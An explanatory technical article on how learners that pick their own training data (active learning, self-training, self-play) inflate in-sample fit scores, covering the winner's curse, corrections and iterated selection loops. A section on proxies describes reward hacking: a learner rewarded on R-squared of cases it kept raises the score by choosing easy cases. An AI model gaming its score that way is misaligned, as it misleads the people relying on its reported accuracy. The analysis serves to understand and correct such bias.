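# Selection-induced optimism and reward hacking when a learner chooses its own training data

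## What it means for a learner to choose its data, and what a fit score measures

In statistics and machine learning, a learner is a procedure that fits a model to examples so that the model can predict other cases. In much current practice, the examples are not drawn at random, although textbook theory mostly assumes they are. Some learners request particular examples, some train on answers they produced themselves, and some language models now write their own exercises. Anyone who judges such a learner by how well it fits its examples needs to know how it got them.

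Suppose a learner has 100 points, each with an input x and an outcome y, and may keep any 50. It fits a straight line to those 50 and reports R-squared, a standard score of fit, on the same 50. There are about $10^{29}$ possible subsets, and the learner can look at the outcomes before it chooses one.

The *population* is the whole distribution of cases that someone wants the learner to be right about. Here it is everything the source of these points could produce, and the 100 points are a small part of it. The *pool* is the set of cases available to the learner, here the 100. The *selected sample* is the 50 it picked and trained on. The *selection rule* is the procedure, fixed or learned, that determines which cases enter the selected sample. "Keep a random half" and "keep the half that lies closest to some line" are both selection rules. They can produce very different reports about the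 same population, even when applied to the same pool.

### What R-squared measures

R-squared compares the variance of the outcomes with the variance of the residuals, which are the gaps between the outcomes and the model's predictions:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{residual variance}}{\text{total variance}}$$

If the outcomes have variance 10 and the residuals have variance 4, R-squared is 0.6, and the model accounts for 60% of the variance. A score of 0 means the model does no better than guessing the average. The score can fall below 0 on cases outside the training set, because a bad enough model does worse than guessing the average.

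*In-sample fit* is any measure of fit computed on the cases the model trained on. An in-sample R-squared accurately describes how close the 50 points lie to the line. In the textbook chapter *Evaluating Statistical Models*, Shalizi (2019) writes that a summary of training data needs no assumption beyond correct arithmetic, but "asserts nothing about the rest of the world". Readers go wrong when they take the in-sample R-squared to describe the population too.

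The population has an R-squared of its own. If the true relation is a line with slope β, and the noise around it has variance σ², then that value is

$$R^2_{\text{pop}} = \frac{\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X)+\sigma^2}$$

The formula comes from *F-Tests, R2, and Other Distractions* (2015), a set of Carnegie Mellon University lecture notes critical of the statistic. One of their criticisms is that R-squared values from different data sets are not comparable. With a slope of 1 and a noise variance of 1, R-squared is 0.5 when the inputs have variance 1 and 0.8 when they have variance 4, although the line and the typical size of its errors are the same. This criticism applies to a learner that picks its cases, because it is also picking its data set. Even a high R-squared doesn't show that the model has the right shape. In the notes, a straight line fitted to simulated data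 from a curve that first falls and then rises has an R-squared of 0.745.

### Optimism without any selection of cases

*Optimism* is the amount by which a model's in-sample fit exceeds its fit in the population. Luo and Zhu (2025), in *Asymptotic Optimism of Random-Design Linear and Kernel Regression Models*, trace the idea to Bradley Efron and treat it as the difference between training error and testing error. They list three test settings, two of which use fresh outcomes at the training inputs, with those inputs either held fixed or treated as a random draw. The third uses fresh outcomes at new inputs. Only a test on new inputs is suitable for a learner that picks its cases, because the population includes inputs that the learner passed over.

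Some optimism arises even when the cases are a perfectly random draw. Give a learner n random points and p predictors that have nothing to do with the outcome, and least squares will still find slopes that help a little. The expected R-squared is

$$E[R^2] = \frac{p}{n-1}$$

This happens because, once the fit has subtracted the mean, n outcomes can vary in only n − 1 directions. Pure noise spreads evenly over these directions on average, and each predictor lets the model fit the noise in one of them. *Mean, mode and median of the coefficient of determination* (Soch, 2025) proves this for normally distributed noise. Its formula looks slightly different because it counts the constant as a predictor.

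With 50 data points and one useless predictor, the expected in-sample R-squared is 1/49, or about 0.02, which hardly matters. With ten useless predictors, it is about 0.20. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) describes the extreme case, in which there are as many predictors as data points and in-sample R-squared is typically 1 even if the population value is 0.

Shalizi explains the mechanism in a way that applies to more than straight lines. For any model fixed in advance, the average error on the training cases equals the expected error on new cases plus a noise term that averages zero. Fitting picks the model with the smallest sum, which is usually small partly because the model is good and partly because its noise term happens to be low. In one simulation, Shalizi draws 20 points from a quadratic curve and fits polynomials of degree 0 to 9. The error on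 those 20 points shrinks as the degree rises, but on 20,000 new points the quadratic does best, and the higher-degree polynomials that had fit the original points better do much worse.

Fitting is already a kind of selection among models, and the learner with 100 points also selects among cases. *Selection-induced optimism* is the part of optimism that comes from choosing the cases or the winning candidate.

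### What adjusted R-squared repairs

Statistical software usually prints a second figure beside R-squared, which charges the model for its predictors:

$$R^2_{\text{adj}} = 1-(1-R^2)\,\frac{n-1}{n-p-1}$$

With useless predictors and random cases this averages zero, as it should. What it estimates, though, is the share of variance that the best linear model would account for in the population, and the learner does not have the best linear model. It has one with coefficients estimated from a few dozen cases. Tipton (2026), in *Designing for Prediction*, derives the score to expect when a model predicts each case after training on all the others. For 50 random cases and ten predictors, with every case about equally influential, that formula and the two above give roughly these expected values:

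| R-squared of the best linear model in the population | In-sample R-squared | Adjusted R-squared | R-squared on left-out cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0 | −0.31 |
| 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.08 |

In the second row, the fitted model's optimism is about 0.36, and the adjustment removes 0.14 of it. The adjustment misses more of the optimism when a few cases sit far from the rest, as happens with heavily skewed predictors. Tipton's formula then gives a lower score on left-out cases, but the adjustment does not change because it depends only on n and p.

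The adjustment also corrects only for predictors in the final model. Vanhove (2016), in *Why reported R² values are often too high*, simulated 10,000 data sets of 25 observations, each with ten predictors weakly related to the outcome. An analyst who always used the first predictor got an average adjusted R-squared of about 4%, close to the true value. An analyst who used whichever of the ten had the strongest correlation got about 21%, although the formula adjusted for one predictor in both cases. This is the *winner's curse*: the best-scoring of several noisy candidates tends to be worse than its score suggests. The formula also has no term for how the learner obtained its n cases, and treats them as a random sample.

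### How a learner comes to choose its data

In *active learning*, the learner picks an unlabelled case and an outside source, such as a person or an experiment, supplies the label. *Improving Generalization with Active Learning* (Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, 1994) defines the term broadly, as any learning in which the program has some control over the inputs it trains on. The learner usually has to choose a case before it sees the label, which the learner with 100 points did not have to do.

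In *self-training*, the learner labels cases itself, keeps some of them, and trains on those labels, called *pseudo-labels*, as if they were correct. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), a recent method for language models, has the model start from broad topic descriptions and generate both the problems and the material for checking them. Its stated limitation is that the check measures whether the model agrees with itself, so an error the model makes consistently still enters training.

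*Self-play* here means that the learner writes its own tasks. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one language model proposes tasks, solves them, and learns from both roles, while an external environment scores the solutions. A designer may also add a *data gate*, a check outside the learner's reward that determines which self-made tasks enter training.

The last route involves no explicit choice of examples. A learner that acts in the world gets data only from the actions it takes. A lender, for example, learns whether the borrowers it approved repay their loans but not whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so its lending policy is its selection rule.

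With language models these routes mix, and it helps to distinguish the source of the questions from the source of the answers. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) uses this distinction to place its method among earlier ones. In STaR, a model trains on its own worked solutions, which the method filters against known answers. In Self-Instruct, the model writes both the questions and the answers. In *The Frontier Must Grow*, the model writes programs and an interpreter runs them to produce the answers. A learner that chooses its questions poorly can remain ignorant of part of the population, even when correct answers come from outside. If it also supplies the answers, it can teach itself falsehoods as well.

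### Why anyone would let it

There is a strong case for letting a learner choose its training data, and Cohn and colleagues open with its simplest form. A boundary somewhere on the line from 0 to 1 separates two classes of points. A learner that receives random labelled points needs on the order of a thousand to locate the boundary to within a thousandth. If the learner can choose which points to have labelled, it needs only ten queries, because it can query the midpoint, discard the half that cannot contain the boundary, and repeat.

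The gains were smaller on real problems. In one test, a neural network had to judge whether an electrical power system was in a secure state, and labeling each example required solving a slow set of equations. With 2,500 random examples, the network erred on 4.82% of test cases. When it chose 2,000 of its 2,500 examples from the region where it was still uncertain, it erred on 4.21%. The test cases were a *holdout* of 14,979 random draws, kept out of training and selection and used only to measure performance, so the evidence for active learning here did not depend on how well the network fitted the examples it had picked.

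The paper assumes labels without noise. It also reports a failure of a naive version of the method, which queried only points where the current network's output was ambiguous. The target was a pair of triangles, and the first random sample contained no point from one of them. The naive version spent ten rounds refining the triangle it had sampled and never found the other.

*Active Learning with Statistical Models* (Cohn, Ghahramani and Jordan, 1995) replaced rules of thumb for choosing data with a calculation of which input should most reduce the variance of the model's predictions, averaged over the whole distribution of inputs. On a simulated two-jointed arm, this method beat random choice and several heuristics. The learner can choose its sample, but its goal is still to reduce variance across the whole population of inputs that matter.

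The aim of active learning is still the same, and *Fault-Tolerant Evaluation for Sample-Efficient Model Performance Estimators* (2026) describes it as a way to reach higher accuracy with fewer labels. *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (2026), a review from materials science, reports a system in which a language model suggests the next experiment. In most settings, the system found the best material after testing less than 30% of the pool. Developers of language models have a further motive. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) argues that expert-made data is expensive and hard to scale, and that a model that has reached its supervisors' level may have little left to learn from human feedback.

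### A wrong score, and a push on the score

A *proxy* is a measurable score that stands in for what someone wants. In-sample R-squared is a proxy when the goal is accuracy in the population. *Reward hacking* is raising the proxy in ways that do not serve, or that harm, the goal; *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for the harmful kind. *Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure tends to lose its meaning once someone optimises it. The economist Charles Goodhart's own version, reprinted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), was about statistical regularities that "collapse once pressure is placed upon" them for purposes of control. The more familiar wording, about a measure that becomes a target, is Marilyn Strathern's from 1997, according to the *Goodhart's Law* entry in FORRT's glossary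 of open scholarship.

A score can be wrong even when nothing is pushing it to be wrong. A learner that keeps a random half of its 100 points and fits ten useless predictors will report an R-squared of about 0.20 when the true value is below zero, even if nothing depends on the result. Conversely, if a firm rewards a learner for its score on a fresh random holdout that it can't see or influence, the score remains an unbiased estimate however large the reward. If the reward is instead R-squared on the half the learner kept, there is both error and pressure, because the learner can raise the score through its choice of cases and training favours choices that do so. This doesn't require any intent to deceive. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) interprets the research on reward hacking in the same way, treating the gap between proxy and true quality as a property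 of the proxy that exists whatever the optimiser intends and widens under pressure.

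## How one round of selection changes R-squared

A learner can raise its in-sample R-squared by choosing cases in three ways. It can pick cases by their inputs, without looking at the outcomes. It can look at the outcomes and keep the cases that lie close to some line. Or it can draw many random samples and keep the one with the highest R-squared. All three can produce the same R-squared, but they affect the model very differently.

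We can compare the selection rules on a simple population. Let x follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), and let y equal x plus independent normal noise with variance 1. The population R-squared is 0.5, as in the earlier example. For selection by inputs or by outcomes, suppose the pool is very large, so that luck plays almost no part and any change in R-squared comes from the selection rule.

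### Choosing by input

The formula for the population R-squared also works for a selected sample. With slope b, noise variance s², and V for the variance of x among the cases the learner keeps, it becomes

$$R^2=\frac{b^2V}{b^2V+s^2}$$

A learner that ignores y when it chooses cannot change b or s², but it can change V. Suppose it keeps the half of the pool with the most extreme x, meaning the top quarter and the bottom quarter. For a normal x, the variance of the kept values is

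$$V = 1+\frac{c\,h}{p}$$

where p is the share of the pool kept in each tail, c is the cut-off, and h is the height of the bell curve at the cut-off. With p = 0.25, the cut-off is 0.674 and the height is 0.318, so V is about 1.86 and R-squared is 1.86/2.86, or 0.65. If the learner keeps only the outer fifth, V is about 3.25 and R-squared is about 0.76.

The model is no worse, because its slope and the typical size of its errors are the same as before and only the spread of x has changed.

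Psychologists have used this selection rule for over a century and call it the extreme groups approach. Preacher, Rucker and colleagues (2005), in *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach*, give an early example from Alfred Binet, who in 1900 compared the 5 most intelligent and the 6 least intelligent children in a class of 32. One of their recent examples, a study of angry drivers, kept the top and bottom quarters of the people it screened, the same rule that raises R-squared from 0.5 to 0.65 here. The same factor, 1 + ch/p, determines the gain in statistical power in their formula, because a wider spread of x makes a real relation easier to detect. They accept the approach as an efficient way to test whether a linear relation exists, but object to reading the resulting R-squared as the strength of that relation in the population.

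A learner can save many labels by labelling only extreme inputs. The precision of its slope estimate depends on the number of cases multiplied by V. The extreme half of the pool retains 93% of that product, and the outer fifth retains 65%. *Extreme Groups Designs* (Preacher, 2015) distinguishes this from post hoc subgrouping, in which a researcher who already has all the outcomes discards the middle. Doing so inflates the score, makes the slope estimate less precise and saves no data collection. The same happens when a learner with 100 labelled points keeps only the 50 most extreme.

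There is a simple correction. Dividing the explained share of the variance by the unexplained share gives

$$\frac{R^2}{1-R^2}=\frac{b^2V}{s^2}$$

so this ratio rises and falls in proportion to V. In the extreme half it is 0.65/0.35, or 1.86. Dividing by the 1.86-fold increase in V gives 1, which corresponds to an R-squared of 0.5. R Documentation's *Correct correlations for restriction of range* has the same correction in terms of correlations, under the name Thorndike Case 2. It works only under conditions that Gross and Fleischman, in *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated*, set out: the relation must be linear, the noise must have the same variance at every x, and the selection must depend on x alone.

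If the true relation is not a straight line, choosing by input can also make the model worse. Sugiyama (2006) explains in *Active Learning in Approximately Linear Regression* that least squares stays unbiased under chosen inputs if the model has the right form, but otherwise the bias can persist however many cases the learner collects. Suppose y is the cube of x and the learner fits a straight line. The best line for the whole population has a slope of 3, but the best line for the middle half of x has a slope of 0.27. Sugiyama's remedy is to weight the chosen cases so that they represent the population again.

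### Choosing by outcome

Now suppose the learner looks at y and keeps the half of the pool with the smallest residuals from the true line. This keeps only the middle half of the normal noise distribution, which reduces the noise variance from 1 to about 0.14. The variance of x stays at 1 because the noise is independent of x, so R-squared becomes 1/1.14, or about 0.875.

The slope is still 1 here, because the rule removes positive and negative errors equally at every x. But the learner overestimates its own accuracy. Its errors have a standard deviation of 0.38 in the selected sample and 1 in the population, so anyone who relies on the in-sample figure will expect errors less than half as large as the real ones.

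Milder versions of this rule are routine in data cleaning. Dropping the 5% of cases with the largest residuals raises R-squared from 0.50 to 0.57, and dropping 10% raises it to about 0.62. Vanhove lists the treatment of outliers among the decisions by which analysts raise R-squared, intentionally or not. Some outliers are recording errors, and removing those makes the sample represent the population better, but the rule here removes correctly recorded data.

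So far the learner has selected with the correct line. Suppose instead that x and y are independent, each with variance 1, so the correct slope and the population R-squared are both 0. The learner selects with the line y = x and keeps the half of the pool nearest to it.

It is easier to see what happens if we replace x and y with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2. These are also independent and have variance 1. Keeping the points near y = x cuts the variance of the difference to 0.143 and does nothing to the sum. Translating back, the kept cases have

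$$\mathrm{Var}(x)=\mathrm{Var}(y)=\frac{1+0.143}{2}=0.571,\qquad \mathrm{Cov}(x,y)=\frac{1-0.143}{2}=0.429$$

The fitted slope is 0.429/0.571, or 0.75. Since x and y have equal variances, R-squared is the square of that, about 0.56.

This time the model itself is wrong. In the population, predicting y as 0.75x gives errors with variance 1 + 0.75², or 1.56, while guessing the average gives errors with variance 1. The fitted model's population R-squared is therefore −0.56, and its optimism is above 1.1. A learner that favoured the line y = −x could keep a different half of the same pool and report the same score for a slope of −0.75.

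A learner can go wrong even if it doesn't use a fitted line to select its data. In the earlier population, where y is x plus noise, keeping the half with the most extreme y raises R-squared to 0.65, the same value as keeping the half with the most extreme x, but it also raises the fitted slope from 1 to 1.30. *Direct Selection*, a textbook chapter, points out that the correction for a correlation works the same way whichever of the two variables was used for selection. The correction would bring both R-squared values back to 0.5, but the learner that selected on y would still have a line that is 30% too steep.

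With a large enough pool, choosing by outcome can make almost any model look perfect. Li and Long (2026) prove this in *The Price of Choosing Examples* for a model whose answers are either right or wrong. Suppose a model errs 90% of the time and the learner picks 50 cases from a pool of 1,000. The model will get about 100 of the 1,000 right, and the learner needs to find only 50 of those. The probability that the learner can report an error rate of zero is above 99.999%. A correction based only on the size of the pool, the number of cases kept and the desired confidence would have to be so large that it made every score nearly meaningless.

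### Choosing the best of many samples

A learner can also inflate its score without examining individual cases. It draws K random samples, fits a model to each, and keeps the sample with the highest R-squared. Selecting the highest score exposes the learner to the winner's curse.

If the candidates are equally good and their scores have independent normal errors with standard deviation σ, the winner's score is too high by

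$$\sigma\, m_K$$

on average, where $m_K$ is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) derives this for bidders who each estimate the value of the same item, and in that setting the highest bidder is simply the one with the largest error. The values of $m_K$ are about 0.56 for two candidates, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty. Growth is slow after the first few, and for very large K it approaches √(2 ln K).

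Selection inflates R-squared less when the candidates are similar. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026), which studies searches over trading strategies, finds that inflation from selection grows with the square root of the logarithm of the effective number of distinct candidates. A thousand samples that share most of their cases count as fewer than a thousand distinct candidates.

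Decision analysts call the same effect the optimizer's curse. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, traces the name to *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006), which considers a decision maker who estimates the value of several alternatives, picks the one with the highest estimate, and later learns its true value. If three alternatives are equally good and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1, the chosen estimate exceeds the true value by 0.85 on average. This happens even though every estimate is right on average before the choice.

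The disappointment shrinks as the alternatives become easier to tell apart, though more slowly than the paper first reported. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) attributes the difference to an error in their simulation. When the true values of the three alternatives are one standard deviation apart, the decision maker finds the best one 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.54 rather than the original 0.22. At two standard deviations, it is 0.21 rather than 0.05.

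The wrong figures closely match a different quantity, the gap between the winning estimate and the true value of the best available option. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that the literature uses the name "winner's curse" both for this gap and for optimism, which is the gap between the winning estimate and the true value of the option actually chosen. Optimism exceeds the first gap by the regret, the value lost by choosing the wrong option, so it is larger whenever the choice can be wrong.

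#### Small samples of pure noise

R-squared is especially easy to inflate this way when the samples are small. Let x and y again be independent, and let each candidate sample have ten points. The distribution of R-squared in such samples is known exactly, which gives these averages:

| Samples to choose from | In-sample R-squared of the best | Its population R-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | −0.26 |
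| 10 | 0.37 | −0.63 |
| 100 | 0.62 | −0.98 |

The best of 100 samples has a higher R-squared than an unselected sample from the population in which x accounts for half the variance, but predictions based on the selected sample have about twice the squared error of guessing the average.

Larger samples make the damage to the model much smaller. Suppose each candidate sample has 50 points and comes from the population in which y is x plus noise. R-squared then varies between samples with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so the highest of ten should be about 0.65. The line fitted to that sample has an average slope of roughly 1.15, because samples with a steep slope also tend to have a high R-squared. In the population, this line's R-squared is about 0.47, well below the 0.65 on the selected sample but close to the 0.48 for a line fitted to a single random sample.

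If a learner can choose the size of its samples as well as their contents, small samples will also tend to win, because their scores are noisier and so more likely to be extreme. *Decision System Engineering* gives the example of a bidder with a perfect estimate competing against nine bidders with noisy ones. The bidder with the perfect estimate wins only when all nine others err on the low side, which happens about once in 500 contests.

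#### Why separate samples are worse than a shared test

Choosing among samples also inflates the score so much because each candidate is scored on its own cases, and some sets are easier than others. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, measured this effect when picking the best of eight configurations of a small language model, using a total of 64 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. When all eight configurations answered the same 64 questions, the winner's score exceeded the true accuracy of the best configuration by 3.09 percentage points. When each answered eight questions of its own, the excess was 18.87 points.

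The winner's score exceeded its true accuracy by 3.5 points with shared questions and 21.4 points with separate ones. Part of the difference arises because eight questions give a noisier score than 64. The rest arises because a hard question on a shared test lowers most candidates' scores together, which has little effect on which one wins. Across all the comparisons that could be measured precisely, separate questions produced a median of 4.85 times as much optimism as shared ones.

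They also proved how bad the problem can get when the noise isn't normal. For M candidates with independent errors whose variances add up to a total of W, the expected overstatement is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{M-1}{2M}}\,\sqrt{W}$$

and no smaller bound holds for every kind of noise. With ten candidates that each have a standard deviation of σ, this comes to 2.12σ, compared with 1.54σ for normal noise.

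#### From a few candidates to every possible subset

If the learner compares every possible half of its pool, rather than ten or a hundred samples, it ends up with the cases that lie closest to a line and is therefore choosing cases by their outcomes.

Li and Long's work covers this whole range with one formula. For scores between 0 and 1, such as error rates, choosing among M fixed candidates on k cases produces an expected optimism of at most

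$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln M}{2k}}$$

With 64 candidates and 64 cases, the limit is 0.18. If the learner can choose any 50 of 100 cases, the limit is 0.82, which rules out very little on a scale from 0 to 1.

These are upper limits, and ordinary searches may fall far below them. Li and Long had two language models sort banking customers' questions into 77 categories, using whichever of 64 prompt designs did best on 64 validation questions. The average optimism was 0.023 for one model and 0.028 for the other. The designs were tested on the same questions, made many of the same mistakes, and differed in true quality, all of which reduces the winner's curse.

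### Correcting the winner's score

Smith and Winkler's own remedy is to shrink the estimates before comparing them. If the candidates' true qualities have variance T and the errors have variance σ², the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences is

$$\lambda=\frac{T}{T+\sigma^2}$$

In the simplest version, the decision maker moves each score toward the average of all the candidates, keeping only a fraction λ of its original distance from that average. If the model behind λ is right, the expected disappointment is zero. If the candidates are equally good, λ is 0 and every score shrinks to the average. Smith and Winkler call the approach "disciplined skepticism".

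Without shrinkage, the amount by which the winner's score is overstated also depends on λ. *Decision System Engineering* gives this overstatement as σ√(1−λ) times $m_K$. If three quarters of the variation in scores is real, the overstatement is half what it would be among equally good candidates. In practice, λ is hard to estimate because we have to use the same scores to estimate both how much the candidates differ and how noisy the scores are.

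McLatchie and Vehtari (2023), in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, avoid part of that difficulty by asking how high the best score would be if no candidate beat a simple baseline. (An order statistic is a value identified by its rank, such as the highest of K scores.) They start from cross-validation, which scores each model on left-out cases. They estimate the spread σ from the upper half of the candidates' scores relative to the baseline, and approximate the expected maximum as

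$$S_K=\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{2K}\right)$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on the standard normal curve. For ten candidates this gives 1.64, a little above the exact 1.54, so it errs on the side of caution. If the best candidate's lead over the baseline is less than $S_K\sigma$, they treat the candidates as practically equivalent.

In one of their simulations, each data set had 100 cases, and only one predictor was related to the outcome. The bias was negligible with two candidate models. With 100 candidates, it was unsafe to trust the winner until the real predictor's coefficient reached about 0.3, where it explained about 9% of the variance.

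They extend the method to forward search, which adds the best remaining predictor at each step. When the best predictor's lead is small enough to be luck, they subtract 1.5 times $S_K\sigma$ from the measured improvement. They acknowledge that the factor of 1.5 rests on a single published example. With 100 possible predictors, the correction roughly identified the point where further predictors stopped helping, although it underestimated the bias somewhat when there were only 100 cases. On four real data sets, it corrected too little in some places and too much in one. It takes far less computation than rerunning the entire selection many times. The method assumes that the scores are independent and roughly normal, and they provide a diagnostic for when the upper tail is too heavy.

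A correction that leaves out selection underestimates optimism by more as the number of candidates grows. *Does a Developed Comorbidity Index Really Add Value? (2026)* uses the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data, to evaluate medical risk scores. On a measure of how well a score ranks patients, a bootstrap without the selection step underestimated optimism by 0.006 with one candidate and 0.052 with 100. With 100 candidates, its confidence intervals contained the true value only 70% of the time. A bootstrap that included the selection step underestimated optimism by 0.020, and its intervals stayed close to their stated coverage.

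Adjusted R-squared does not replace such a correction. In a simulation in *An Entropy-based Coefficient of Determination with Adjustment of Optimization Bias* (2026), a procedure chose the order in which 90 predictors entered a model of 500 cases. As the predictors entered, the raw R-squared approached 1 even though the true value was about 0.75, and the usual adjustments did not bring it down to that value.

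### When selection lowers the score

By the same formula, choosing by input can also lower R-squared. If the learner keeps the middle half of x instead of the extreme half, V falls to 0.14 and R-squared to about 0.12. If it keeps every case with x above the average, V is 0.36 and R-squared is 0.27. The estimated slope is still right on average in both samples, but it is much less precise in the middle half, which contains half of the pool's cases but only 7% of the information about the slope.

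Psychologists call this range restriction, and they often encounter it because colleges and employers use the tests being studied to select people. *Direct Selection* uses the scores of several hundred people on two American college admissions tests, the SAT and the ACT. The correlation between the tests is 0.66 in the full group and 0.43 among people with SAT scores above 1200, so R-squared falls from 0.44 to 0.18. The standard correction raises the 0.43 to about 0.68, close to the full group's 0.66.

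That correction needs the right spread of x and the right selection rule. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that corrections in their field often used neither. When an employer hires the top half of applicants on a test, the standard deviation of the test scores falls to 0.60 of its original value, and a large correction is appropriate. But many studies gave a new test to people already hired on some other basis. The standard deviation then usually stays above 0.90 of its original value, and little correction is necessary. When Sackett and colleagues revised the corrections, the average correlations between most hiring methods and job performance were 0.10 to 0.20 lower than in earlier summaries.

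Choosing hard or surprising cases also lowers R-squared. If the learner keeps the half of the pool with the largest residuals from the true line, the noise variance rises to 1.86 and R-squared falls to 0.35, while the slope stays at 1. An active learner that selects the cases it is most uncertain about for labeling may score poorly on its own training cases for a similar reason, even while its predictions for the population improve.

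However, a model with a low R-squared can still be misleading. A learner that keeps only cases with above-average y gets an R-squared of 0.27, the same as if it had kept cases with above-average x, but its slope falls to 0.53. If x and y are independent and the learner keeps the half of the pool that most contradicts the pattern y = x, meaning the cases farthest from that line, it finds a false negative relationship with a slope of −0.30 and an R-squared of 0.09.

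The winner's curse can also make an update's measured gain too small. Suppose a team picks a language model because it did well on a test set, updates it, and measures the gain on the same test set. The original model's score is probably too high, so the update is less likely to look like an improvement. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (2026) proves that if the update truly makes no difference, the measured gain is zero or negative on average. This protection against overstated gains isn't general, because the paper also constructs a case in which the updated model's score is inflated by more than the original's.

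| Route | Selection rule | Effect on R-squared | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| By input | Half with the most extreme x | 0.50 → 0.65 | None if the relation is a straight line |
| By input | Outer fifth of x | 0.50 → 0.76 | None if the relation is a straight line |
| By input | Middle half of x | 0.50 → 0.12 | Slope right on average but imprecise |
| By outcome | Half with the smallest residuals from the true line | 0.50 → 0.875 | Slope right; expected errors far too small |
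| By outcome | Half with the largest residuals from the true line | 0.50 → 0.35 | Slope right; expected errors too large |
| By outcome | Half with the most extreme y | 0.50 → 0.65 | Slope 1.30 instead of 1 |
| By outcome | Half nearest y = x when x and y are independent | 0 → 0.56 | Slope 0.75 instead of 0 |
| Best of many | Best of 10 samples of 50 cases | 0.50 → about 0.65 | Slope about 15% too steep |
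| Best of many | Best of 100 samples of 10 cases when x and y are independent | 0 → 0.62 | False line with about twice the squared error of guessing the average |

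## What happens when selecting and fitting are repeated

A learner that has fitted a model to its selected sample can use that model to select again, refit, and repeat the process for many rounds. An error from the first round may grow, shrink or stay the same, depending largely on whether cases rejected in one round can be selected in the next.

### Two loops on pure noise

In the earlier example, x and y were independent in a very large pool. After one round of keeping the half of the points nearest to y = x, the learner had a slope of 0.75 instead of 0 and an in-sample R-squared of about 0.56.

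If the learner deletes the points it rejects, it starts the next round with only the survivors. It then keeps the half of them nearest to y = x, a quarter of the original pool, and the slope rises to 0.94 and R-squared to 0.87. Another halving raises them to 0.98 and 0.97. In this population, a line with slope b has a population R-squared of −b², so the true R-squared falls from −0.56 to −0.87 and then to −0.97 while the reported value rises.

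Now suppose the learner deletes nothing. Each round it goes back to the whole pool and keeps the half nearest to the line it fitted last. If that line has slope b, the next slope is

$$b_{\text{next}}=\frac{b\,(1-v)}{1+v\,b^2}$$

where v is the variance of the kept points at right angles to the line. Keeping half of the pool makes v equal to 0.143. Starting from y = x, the loop runs as follows:

| Round | Slope | In-sample R-squared | Population R-squared | Residual variance in the selected sample |
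|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.56 | −0.56 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.54 | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.50 | −0.24 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.38 | −0.11 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.15 |

The slope shrinks because the kept points form a band with some width, so their x-values vary across the line as well as along it. This extra variation makes the least-squares line flatter. When the learner selects again around the flatter line, it includes points that don't fit the old one.

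Deleting the rejected points weakens this correction until it has almost no effect, because the points that could have corrected the slope are no longer in the pool. If the learner deletes points and narrows around its own latest line rather than y = x, v drops to 0.034 in the second round and 0.008 in the third. The slope goes from 0.75 to 0.71 to 0.70 and then hardly moves, while R-squared rises to 0.87 and then 0.96. A lender that learns only from the loans it approved has a similar problem.

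In-sample R-squared rises in the loop that entrenches the error and falls in the loop that removes it, so anyone who used it to choose between these two loops would pick the wrong one.

Letting rejected cases return is not always enough. Suppose half of the pool lies exactly on y = x and the other half exactly on y = −x. A learner that begins with y = x keeps all the points on that line, fits a slope of 1 with an in-sample R-squared of 1, and selects the same points in every later round, even though the rejected points could return. The best straight line for this population is flat, and the learner's line has a population R-squared of −1. If the learner had begun with y = −x, it would have settled on a slope of −1 in the same way. Pure noise has no second pattern to settle on, which is why the loop that lets cases return does so well there.

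### The same loop as a defence against outliers

Statisticians use the returning loop deliberately. A single extreme observation can pull a least-squares line anywhere. *Least Median of Squares Regression* (Rousseeuw, 1984) explains this using the *breakdown point*, the smallest share of bad data that can drive an estimate arbitrarily far off. For least squares, this share is effectively zero.

*Least trimmed squares*, which Rousseeuw introduced in the same year, fits a line to whichever subset of a given size gives the smallest sum of squared residuals. If it keeps about half the cases, the fit can withstand corruption in almost half of the full dataset. Keeping three quarters lowers this protection to about a quarter but discards fewer good observations.

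There are too many subsets to try each one. The popular shortcut is FAST-LTS, described by Rousseeuw and Van Driessen in *Computing LTS Regression for Large Data Sets* (2006). It starts from some line, keeps the cases with the smallest residuals, refits, and repeats. The sum of squared residuals cannot rise, because refitting finds the line with the smallest sum for the current cases, and reselecting finds the cases with the smallest residuals from that line. *Fast Adaptive Algorithm for Robust Evaluation of Quality of Experience* (2014) uses this argument in a short proof for a similar loop. Since there are only finitely many subsets, the loop must eventually stop, and it stops at a local minimum, where no small change to the model improves the objective.

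This proof doesn't depend on whether x predicts y, so it also holds for the loops on pure noise. In the returning loop, the residual variance falls every round, from 0.25 towards 0.14. R-squared falls too, because the outcomes of the kept cases lose their spread faster than the residuals do. When the learner deletes its rejects and narrows around y = x, the residual variance falls much faster, from 0.25 to 0.06 in a single round. The steady improvement comes from the procedure and would appear with any data.

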